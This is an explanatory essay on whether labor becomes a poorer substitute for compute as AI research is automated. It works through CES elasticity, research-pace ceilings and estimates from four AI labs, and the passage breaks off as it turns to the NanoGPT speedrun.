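# Why labor might become a poorer substitute for compute as AI research is automated

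## Labor, compute and the elasticity between them

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find better algorithms, data and training procedures. Forecasters call the second kind of improvement software progress. One measure of it is the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

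Software progress has two main inputs. Cognitive labor (L) is the work of having ideas, planning experiments, writing code and interpreting results. People did nearly all of it until recently, but AI systems now do a growing share. Experimental compute (K) is the computing power used for research experiments. It excludes the computing power used to run AI systems doing research and to carry out a model's final training run before release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

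The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily labor replaces compute in producing research progress. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, they are complements and extra labor can't make up for missing compute past some point. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on σ because they assume that research labor multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI systems improve AI software, which yields more and better AI researchers, and progress accelerates. The standard formula treats σ as a constant, but it might fall as AI takes over research. Forecasts that assume today's value would then overestimate the speed of progress.

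### What researchers and chips each contribute

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new optimizer, the rule by which a model adjusts its internal weights during training, would train language models faster. To find out, someone has to train models with the old and new optimizers and compare them, usually at several sizes and with several settings, because poorly chosen settings can make the better optimizer look worse. This takes labor to come up with the idea, write the code, plan the experiment and interpret the results, and compute to train the models.

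Labor can replace some experimental runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025) list three ways in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*: designing experiments more carefully, choosing better which ones to run, and using small trials to improve the large ones. They also give the skeptics' reply that ideas must eventually be tested in compute-intensive experiments. Their estimates for four AI companies suggest that labor and compute are substitutes under one way of counting compute and complements under another.

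Automating AI research could greatly raise the ratio of labor to compute. A company cannot hire a thousand times its present research staff, but it can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much research labor those copies could supply. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as equivalent to a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a tenfold uncertainty either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the bottom of the range would be roughly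 a thousandfold increase. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match human experts and cost no more to run than today's models, and these are strong assumptions.

Software progress then adds to the count. Whitfill and Wu write labor as the number of human researchers plus A × (inference compute) ÷ c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, inference compute is the computing power that runs AI systems, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs. Double A, and the same chips run twice as many researchers. The chips themselves grow far more slowly, since new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. (Better algorithms may also stretch experimental compute further, but how far depends on how large the experiments have to be.)

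Some of this shift has already happened. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. L/K can therefore rise both because AI adds labor and because it leaves less compute for experiments.

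### The CES function and its ceilings

Economists usually describe a pair of inputs like this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, a research organization, labels a rough research note:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

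Y is the pace of software progress and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The function raises each input to the power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average, then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. ρ controls how much the scarcer input dominates that average. At ρ = 1, the function is an ordinary weighted average, and a unit of labor always replaces the same amount of compute. At ρ = 0, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and σ equals 1. As ρ goes far below zero, σ approaches 0 and output depends only on whichever input is smaller. σ also describes how a lab responds to prices, which Whitfill and Wu use for their estimates. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimizing lab raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

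K, L and Y are each measured as a multiple of today's level, so all three equal 1 now. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, the labor term vanishes, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). This limit is the ceiling on the pace of research when compute is fixed. For equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. The same formula gives the rest of this table.

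| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

A modest change in σ makes a large difference when labor increases greatly. At σ = 0.71, a thousandfold increase in labor takes a lab most of the way to its ceiling, while at 0.83 it takes the lab about a third of the way. Economic estimates for other industries, as Davidson reports them, range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used a value of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and argued that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before improving efficiency tenfold. Davidson could not work out exactly where the tenfold figure came from, but a ceiling of about six times today's pace makes the general worry about fizzling out understandable.

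The elasticity σ matters even more once faster research increases the supply of AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithm quality improves in each period by an amount proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is the CES function. The exponent φ (phi) captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as the field advances, and λ (lambda) captures the penalty for many people working in parallel. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if φ exceeds 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed human staff would then also produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, the requirement loosens to φ + λ > 1, which they consider at least possible. These results describe the long run. A lab with σ at 0.83 could still move ten times as fast as today for some time, which would be a very big event even if the speedup later faded.

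### Labor's output elasticity is a different number

People often confuse σ with labor's output elasticity, s, which is the percentage rise in research output from 1% more labor with compute fixed. Output elasticity measures how much labor matters at the present mix of inputs, while σ determines how quickly that changes as the mix changes.

The CES function ties them together. Doubling both inputs doubles Y, so the two output elasticities add up to 1, and compute's is 1 − s. Their ratio, (1 − s)/s, equals the ratio of the two terms inside the brackets, αK^ρ to (1 − α)L^ρ. Since −ρ is the same as 1/σ − 1, it follows that

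(1 − s)/s is multiplied by (growth in L/K)^(1/σ − 1).

If a lab starts at s = 0.5, where the ratio (1 − s)/s is 1, and L/K then rises 100-fold, the effect on s depends on σ. At σ = 0.83, the exponent is about 0.2, so the ratio rises to about 2.5 and s falls to 0.28. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises to 100 and s falls to 0.01, which means that a further 1% of labor adds 0.01% to the pace of progress. At σ = 1, the exponent is zero and s stays at 0.5.

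Company accounts offer a way to estimate s. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a firm minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. If an extra dollar spent on researchers bought more progress than one spent on chips, the firm would move money to researchers until the returns were equal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this reasoning to research in general. In US data, labor accounts for around 70% of research and development spending, which implies an s of about 0.7. For AI, s may be much lower. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models.

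The ceiling depends heavily on the starting value of s. At σ = 0.83, it is about 410 times today's pace if s starts at 0.7, and about 8 times if s starts at one third. With today's inputs set to 1, s today is 1 − α. In the Forethought note, Davidson fixes α at 0.5 and calls it the less important parameter, which is hard to accept, at least for the ceiling.

### A falling σ and what resembles it

In the worked example, s fell a long way while σ stayed constant. If σ itself falls, the same proportional rise in L/K shifts importance from labor to compute by a larger factor than before. Suppose the example continues from s = 0.28 and L/K rises another 100-fold. With σ still at 0.83, s falls to 0.14, but if σ has dropped to 0.5, s falls to 0.004. On logarithmic axes, (1 − s)/s against L/K is a straight line when σ is constant, and the line steepens when σ falls. One measurement of s is not enough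 to infer σ. Two measurements, at different ratios of labor to compute, give an average σ between them. Detecting a fall in σ takes at least three, and the rest of the function must not change between measurements.

Four other things slow research in ways that look like a fall in σ. The easiest to mistake for one is adding labor while σ stays constant and below 1. At σ = 0.83, with compute fixed, the first 100-fold increase in labor brings the pace to 6 times today's, and another tenfold increase brings it only to 10 times. Each new batch of AI researchers achieves less than the one before even though σ hasn't changed, and someone inside the lab who noticed this might wrongly conclude that labor was becoming a worse substitute for compute.

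Ideas can also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains the field could make only once: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Using up such gains slows a lab that doubles both its researchers and its chips just as it slows one that adds only researchers, so this effect belongs in φ. In principle, one could test for it by scaling both inputs together and seeing whether progress still slows.

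The L in the formula is effective work, which may be less than the headcount suggests. If a thousand AI researchers duplicate one another so much that they do the work of a hundred, the lab belongs in the table's 100-fold column instead of the 1,000-fold column. Its pace is then 6 instead of 10, with σ still at 0.83. Whitfill and Wu give duplication its own parameter, λ, separate from σ, and so does Tadepalli. An analyst who lowers both λ and σ because AI researchers repeat each other's work counts the duplication twice.

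The weight on compute, α, can change too. Tadepalli's model shows how, although its compute runs AI researchers and its scarce input is human labor. As AI becomes able to do more research tasks, the weights shift away from humans and the ceiling rises. In the baseline calibration, it rises about elevenfold for each doubling of cumulative research, while σ stays at 0.61. The weight on experimental compute could instead rise, if the remaining work needs big runs. At σ = 0.83, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, roughly the same ceiling as lowering σ to 0.71 with equal weights. These two cases can be distinguished by s at today's mix of inputs, which is 0.3 with the heavier weight on compute and 0.5 with equal weights.

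In each case that follows, finding that AI-driven research slows down or relies more on compute is evidence of a falling σ only if a constant σ, ideas becoming harder to find, weaker labor or a changed weight would not explain it equally well.

People have proposed three reasons why σ might really fall. First, researchers substitute labor for compute by using methods that save compute, such as stopping hopeless runs early, and the easy methods may run out. Second, some algorithmic improvements show their benefit only in large models, so confirming them takes large runs however clever the researchers are. Third, automated researchers tend to have the same ideas, so adding more of them yields few new things to try, though on its face this looks more like a drop in labor's productivity than a drop in σ.

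### The case for a higher σ

Davidson expects the opposite. His argument draws on work by the economist Charles Jones. *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) addresses a puzzle about whole economies. Most estimates put the elasticity between capital and labor below 1, yet economies have grown steadily while equipment got cheaper and more plentiful, which in standard growth theory requires an elasticity of exactly 1. Jones explained this by separating the short run from the long run. A production technique is an idea that suits one particular mix of inputs, so adding much more of one input soon stops raising output. Over time, firms discover techniques that suit the new mix, and by switching to them they can substitute one input for another more easily than any single technique allows.

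Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, shows that such switching raises σ all the way to 1 if ideas follow a Pareto distribution. In that distribution, the chance that a new record beats the old one by more than 5% is the same however high the old record is. Top incomes follow this pattern, but heights don't, because the chance that the next record-holder is more than 5% taller shrinks as the record rises.

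Applied to AI research, the argument is that labs have built their methods around scarce researchers. If millions of AI researchers arrived tomorrow, progress would at first run into the compute bottleneck, much as the skeptics say. The AI researchers would then reorganize the work to make good use of abundant labor. Because they think fast, this might take days or weeks instead of the years or decades an ordinary industry needs, and an observer might just measure σ close to 1. Davidson adds a toy example, which he thinks comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which infinitely many AI researchers simulate experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Nobody would do this in practice, but it means that a strict ceiling cannot be right in the limit.

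Reorganization seems likely, but whether it brings σ near 1 and keeps it there depends on the Pareto condition, for which the argument is weaker. If the ways of drawing progress out of a unit of compute are distributed like people's heights, with the best possible method not far above the current one, then switching methods raises the ceiling only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, whose efficiency can at most double if it is already 50%. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Jones's evidence that ideas follow a Pareto distribution comes from sources such as patent values and scientific publications, and he acknowledges that studies often struggle to distinguish it from a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner upper tail. Finding better research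 methods is also itself research, and checking that they work may require experiments.

The CES function with σ below 1 is a "weakest link" function, in which one stalled input stalls everything. Davidson also thinks a "strongest link" picture may fit AI better. Labs might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or have models generate the data that trains their successors. Each route has its own σ, labs will take whichever is most favorable, and compute stops the explosion only if it blocks all of them. This argument is persuasive if the routes are alternatives, but Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where they are not. If a system needs two processes, and its total compute is the sum of the compute each one uses, then improving one without limit still leaves the compute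 used by the other, and overall progress stalls at that level.

In the Forethought note, Davidson gives further reasons to distrust low estimates of σ. The economic studies typically cover situations in which L/K varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, so he would raise the estimate of σ. Part of that correction seems misplaced, since smarter workers may amount to more effective labor at the same σ. Low estimates also imply a ceiling on the pace of progress. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, given everything that abundant labor could do to make experiments more efficient and better, though he allows that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling and argue for it.

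He estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion but could well block later ones. Very tentatively, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says the choice of σ within his range makes no big difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, however, a thousandfold increase in labor already gives a pace of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other, a more than threefold difference. The calculation also holds σ fixed along each curve. If labs reorganized quickly and then used up the good methods, σ would rise first and fall afterwards, and measurements from the early period would overstate how well labor could substitute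 for compute later.

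## The estimates from four AI companies

Until 2025, forecasters had no estimate of σ for the companies that build the largest models, so Epoch AI borrowed one from US manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate it for these companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the same model and got a σ of about 2.6 from one and about zero from the other.

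### How prices reveal σ

Outsiders can't watch a lab swap chips for researchers, but they can look at what labs bought as prices changed. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How strongly a cost-minimizing lab responds depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor. If σ is 0.5, the lab buys about 3 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of its budget falls. If σ is 1, it buys 10 times as much and the shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it buys 100 times as much and compute's share rises. The two inputs are substitutes if the budget share of the one that gets cheaper grows, and complements if it shrinks.

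The data behind the estimates vary a lot in quality. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include all staff, not just researchers. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used financial statements from DeepMind and from OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. For compute, they used the cloud rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

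They had almost no data on research compute. A news report said that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's split of 90% for experiments and 10% for final training implies a ratio 27 times as high, though the two sources may define training differently.

The regression has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year (though the years the paper lists for each company add up to only 25). It gives each company its own constant but fits a single σ for all of them.

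### The same purchases, read two ways

In the first version, K is raw research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. Compute became cheaper and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if compute were a good substitute for labor.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments that grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. If labs can learn as much from runs a thousandth of that size, they can run a thousand times as many, but a constant multiple doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

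Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls to a tenth while frontier runs grow 100-fold, an experiment of the same relative size costs 10 times as much. On this reading, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, as they would if labor couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

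Whitfill and Wu reran both versions on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
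| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row uses local wages for skilled workers to predict each company's ratio of wages to compute prices. This guards against the possibility that something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both wages and the use of compute.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They think the raw version has better data but argue that it fails a test. If it were right, controlling for training compute should not change σ, but σ changes enormously. The test is unfair because research compute in these data is always a third of training compute, so controlling for one removes all the variation in the other and leaves only headcount to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcounts barely moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence for near-perfect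 complementarity. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much, because they in effect assume that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

The spending data can't show whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence a year later and called it mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow that way, and they ask for more data on whether they must.

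### Counting better algorithms as cheaper compute

Readers of an early version raised a different problem with the 2.58 estimate. If a better algorithm halves the compute that a training run needs, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so compute was getting cheaper faster than rental prices suggest. The authors agreed and adjusted the price of compute, assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months. This gave a σ of 0.89. The near-frontier estimate hardly changes, because better algorithms increase the effective compute for research and for the frontier run by the same factor, which cancels out.

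The 0.89 estimate is among the paper's robustness checks, all of which Whitfill and Wu describe as finding substitutes in the raw version. But a value below 1 makes the inputs weak complements. The difference matters less than it sounds, because with equal weights on labor and compute, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace, and the standard error of 0.10 means σ could be slightly above 1.

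The adjustment also looks incomplete. More efficient algorithms lower the price of effective compute but also raise its quantity, so both sides of the equation should change. Whitfill and Wu seem to have changed only the price. Adding the same steady growth to both sides moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1, but not below it. If the data were smooth trends, the two published figures, 2.58 and 0.89, would imply a corrected σ of about 1.5. Rerunning the regression would settle this, but for now the 0.89 is poor evidence that σ is below 1.

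### Doubts about quantities and prices

Another reader converted the compute figures into dollars. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, they imply research compute worth about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. This undercount of more than thirtyfold need not affect σ, because if true research compute is always the same multiple of the estimate, the multiple is absorbed into the constant. The authors made this point in reply and added that the multiple can even vary, as long as it is unrelated to relative prices.

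That condition is doubtful, because the undercount may well have grown over the decade if labs came to run more experiments for each model they released. Compute per researcher would then have risen faster than it did in the data. Since compute also became cheaper relative to labor over that period, the raw version would understate σ.

The method also assumes that companies pay market prices and choose the cheapest mix of inputs. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and doubling its chips would raise it by 18%, which makes labor about 2.5 times as important as compute. But the same reader's figures had Anthropic spending only 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute. If σ is 1 and the company minimizes its costs, those two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied with figures for OpenAI, which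 he considered the best available data. They show that it spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. If the reader's guess about output also holds for OpenAI, the two ratios would differ by a factor of about 3.5.

Several factors could explain a gap. Labs get some of their compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not pay the market rate for it. They pay staff largely in shares, whose value has multiplied. They may also buy chips to serve customers, or stockpile them for later research. A lab can take on only so many new people a year. Whitfill accepted that hiring frictions and bulk discounts would bias σ if they changed over time, and suggested controlling for past headcount. Hiring limits probably bias σ upward, because labs that wanted more researchers than they could take on would have bought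 chips instead, which looks like easy substitution in the regression.

### Why one fitted σ can't show a trend

On logarithmic axes the estimating equation is a straight line, and σ is its slope. If σ had fallen from 3 to 2 during the decade, the fit would have produced an estimate between the two. The table gives only weak evidence of a decline. The raw estimate drops from 2.58 for all years to 1.49 for 2020 onwards, but the later estimate rests on 16 observations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the all-years estimate. The mix of companies also changed, because Anthropic and DeepSeek enter the data only in 2022 and 2023.

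The equation also holds the weight on compute, α, constant. Suppose labs learned around 2020 that larger models work better, and moved to research methods that need more compute. Compute per researcher would have risen for a reason unrelated to prices, and the regression would have attributed the rise to σ.

The sample also covers the wrong range of L/K, the ratio of labor to compute. Automation could raise this ratio a thousandfold or more, but between 2014 and 2024 it fell at the labs as raw compute per employee rose. In the near-frontier version, labor per experiment rose, but only as fast as headcount.

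Finally, the estimates are based on human labor. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, and dropping the 2024 data makes little difference to their results. They also treat all researchers as identical. A researcher who thinks fifty times faster than a human might save a lot of compute by studying each result before starting the next run, but no company could hire one, so data on past purchases can't show whether this is true.

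An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), estimated σ without using prices. Its data came from computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, with 96 results in image classification and 40 in object detection. The study related each model's improvement over earlier work to the model's compute and a score for its authors' skill, which a neural network inferred from their publication records. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1 and are slightly above it where the study had the most data.

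Besiroglu and colleagues used a translog function, which adds a squared term to the Cobb-Douglas form. A translog generally lets σ vary with the mix of inputs, but they derived theirs as an approximation to a CES function near σ = 1, so it yields one σ for each set of models and can't reveal a trend. It is also least accurate when σ is far from 1. Their compute figures cover the published models but not the experiments that led to them. The study is useful as history because it suggests that, when models were small, labor and compute were about as substitutable as Cobb-Douglas assumes.

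### A burst that dies out

One reader suggested that σ might change as the industry grows. Whitfill agreed, and said that if σ fell over time, an explosion might last for a while and then fizzle out once σ dropped below 1.

The conditions for explosive growth in his paper with Wu show how this could happen. Their formula for the pace of algorithmic progress was A^φ × F^λ. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, labor grows in proportion to A, so in the long run the formula behaves like A raised to a single exponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains why the threshold for that exponent is 1. At 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes equally long. Above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and below 1 each is slower.

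As an illustration, take φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5:

| σ | Long-run exponent | Value | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ | 1.3 | 19% shorter than the last |
| exactly 1 | φ + λ(1 − α) | 0.9 | 7% longer |
| below 1 | φ | 0.5 | 41% longer |

With an exponent of 1.3, infinitely many doublings would take only a little over five times as long as the first one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formula would describe only part of the growth, until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. A falling σ could be one such factor, since it would move a lab from the top row of the table to the bottom.

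These results describe the long run, but a burst depends on whether progress accelerates in the short run. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates at any given moment when φ + λs is above 1, where s is labor's output elasticity. With the same numbers, s has to exceed 0.625. The requirement is stricter while people still do part of the research, because better algorithms multiply only the AI part. The long-run conditions follow from this short-run one because s changes as labor grows relative to compute. It rises toward 1 if σ is above 1, stays at 0.5 if σ is 1, and falls toward zero if σ is below 1.

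Suppose a lab starts with s at 0.5 and σ at 1.5. The sum is 0.9, so progress isn't accelerating yet. As L/K rises, so does s, which passes 0.625 once L/K has grown about 4.6-fold. When L/K has grown 100-fold, s is 0.82 and the sum is 1.16. If σ then drops to 0.5, s starts to fall and returns to 0.625 after L/K grows by only another factor of 2.8. Progress is fastest at that point and slows afterward.

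However, a burst followed by a stall would not prove that σ had fallen, because a constant σ can produce much the same pattern. A lab with s at 0.7 and a constant σ of 0.83 starts with a sum of 1.06, so its progress accelerates. Because σ is below 1, s declines as L/K rises, and the acceleration ends once L/K has risen 5.4-fold.

Whether a burst can start depends on s, and estimates of s vary as widely as estimates of σ. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies an s of 0.41, and so a sum of 0.83. The estimates from computer vision imply an s between 0.56 and 0.71, a range that spans the threshold. The values of φ and λ are illustrative, so none of this is a forecast.

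Economists also disagree about what to call a temporary rise in the growth rate. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion excludes it. Cunningham and colleagues call it a growth spurt and think that even a local acceleration would be notable, which seems right given how far A could rise while it lasted.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which could undermine the whole argument. If efficiency gains apply equally to AI researchers and to experiments, both inputs grow with A, L/K stays constant, and the exponent is φ + λ whatever σ is. In the example that is 1.3, so growth would be explosive even with σ at 0.5. The authors accepted this in reply to readers. If the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates and σ is below 1, the slower kind limits growth. Growth therefore stalls only if experiments gain less from better algorithms than AI researchers do.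 Experiments would gain nothing if they had to grow with ever-larger frontier training runs, but a lab could stop enlarging those runs for a time and reduce the compute needed to train its existing models.

### Measuring σ more than once

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials, which would avoid the problems with prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the four-company findings inconclusive, suggest that labs could randomly vary how much labor and experimental compute teams get. Because this is expensive, they propose using AI labor as a cheaper substitute for people. AI labor is arguably the better choice regardless of cost, since forecasts depend on how well AI researchers replace compute. In 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggested a simpler trial that varies only researchers' compute budgets. They warned that few organizations can afford the frontier-sized run needed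 to test whether a result holds at frontier scale.

A trial could detect a falling σ if it included at least three levels of labor. Suppose every team gets the same compute, and teams get 1, 10 or 100 times the usual amount of AI labor. With equal weights and σ at 0.83 throughout, teams with 10 times the labor work 2.8 times as fast as those with the usual amount, and teams with 100 times the labor work 6 times as fast. If σ drops to 0.5 beyond the tenfold level, the teams with the most labor work only 4.3 times as fast. Duplicated work could cause a similar shortfall, so some teams should get ten times as much of both labor and compute. If those teams work less than ten times as fast, the cause is duplication or poor coordination, because their compute has increased as much as their labor.

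Repeating the trial every year with the methods then in use would show whether σ was changing, and would help to distinguish that from other changes with similar effects. If ideas are getting harder to find, every group slows by the same proportion. A heavier weight on compute is harder to tell from a lower σ. With α at 0.7 and σ at 0.83, the tenfold group works 1.8 times as fast as the smallest, and the 100-fold group works 2.7 times as fast. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the figures are 1.8 and 2.0, so only the 100-fold group's speed distinguishes the two cases.

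Short trials would probably understate σ. A team that suddenly receives 100 times its usual labor will mostly keep using methods designed for scarce labor, whereas according to the Forethought note, labs would reorganize around abundant labor. Teams would need time to adapt before anyone measured their progress.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If the product of the first two answers equals the third, σ is about 1, and if it is smaller, σ is below 1. But doubling is too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, twice the researchers would give 1.41 times the pace at σ = 1, 1.40 times at 0.83 and 1.33 times at 0.5, and no manager can judge that finely. Asking about ten times as many researchers would spread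 the answers out to 3.2, 2.8 and 1.8, but managers would be imagining a lab that none of them has run. Asking the same managers every year would help a little, because any constant bias would cancel when comparing years.

Company accounts could provide a third measure. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report key indicators of automated research. They note that estimating the returns to research requires data on how spending is split among people, experimental compute and compute for running AI researchers. If companies minimize their costs, s for each year is the share of spending that goes to people and AI researchers combined. Detecting a fall in σ would take at least three annual reports, along with L/K for the same years, though the accounts alone couldn't rule out a change in the weight on compute.

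## AI agents speeding up NanoGPT training: do the cheap savings run out?

The first proposed reason for a falling σ is that labs run out of easy ways to save compute. Researchers stop hopeless runs early, write faster kernels, try ideas on small models first, and look for bugs before a run. Sometimes they avoid a run altogether. In tests of *Prime Agent* (2026), a software environment for AI researchers, models tried new optimizers on simulated data before using GPU time to train with them.

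According to the exhaustion argument, researchers find the easy methods first, so each further saving takes more labor. Some methods also have hard limits. A kernel at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. If 60% of a lab's experimental compute goes to runs that fail, early stopping can stretch that compute at most 2.5-fold, even if the lab spots every failure at the start. Once a lab has reached enough of these limits, more labor no longer makes up for missing compute.

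Even if each method can save only a little compute, the total savings can be large because they can multiply. Ten independent methods that each halve the compute needed would together cut it about a thousandfold. But the savings multiply fully only if each method applies to the whole run. If kernels take up 80% of a run's time, doubling their speed makes the run only 1.67 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where changes are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with a model's basic design.

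### An example in which σ falls

A simple function illustrates how running out of savings could lower σ, though it is not an estimate. Let x be the labor per unit of compute, and let each unit of compute produce 1 − e^(−x) of research output. Output per unit of compute then cannot exceed 1, and each equal, small addition of labor closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to 1. For this function, s = x/(e^x − 1) and σ = (1 − s)/x.

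For comparison, the last two columns of the table show the CES function x/(1 + x), in which σ is always 0.5. It has the same ceiling and the same return to the first bit of labor.

| Labor per unit of compute (x) | σ | Output | s | Output with σ fixed at 0.5 | s with σ fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

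Output levels off whether or not σ falls, so a plateau is not enough to show that σ has fallen. Raising x from 1 to 5 increases output by 57% if σ falls and by 67% if it doesn't, and few experiments could detect that difference. The difference becomes obvious only at higher x, where doubling labor from x = 5 to x = 10 adds 0.7% if σ falls and 9% if it doesn't.

The example is a poor forecast for two reasons. First, σ starts at about 0.5, so the function can't show labor turning from a substitute into a complement. Second, the function assumes that a lab has to find its savings again for every unit of compute. That fits monitoring runs and deciding when to stop them, since more runs take more labor, but not kernels, which an engineer writes once and every chip can then use. Running out of better kernels is therefore a case of ideas getting harder to find, which φ captures. σ would fall only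 if labs ran out of methods for using abundant labor productively, and Davidson's case for a higher σ depends on those methods.

### What agents found for up to $10,000

The most detailed public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts web text with a fixed level of accuracy. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

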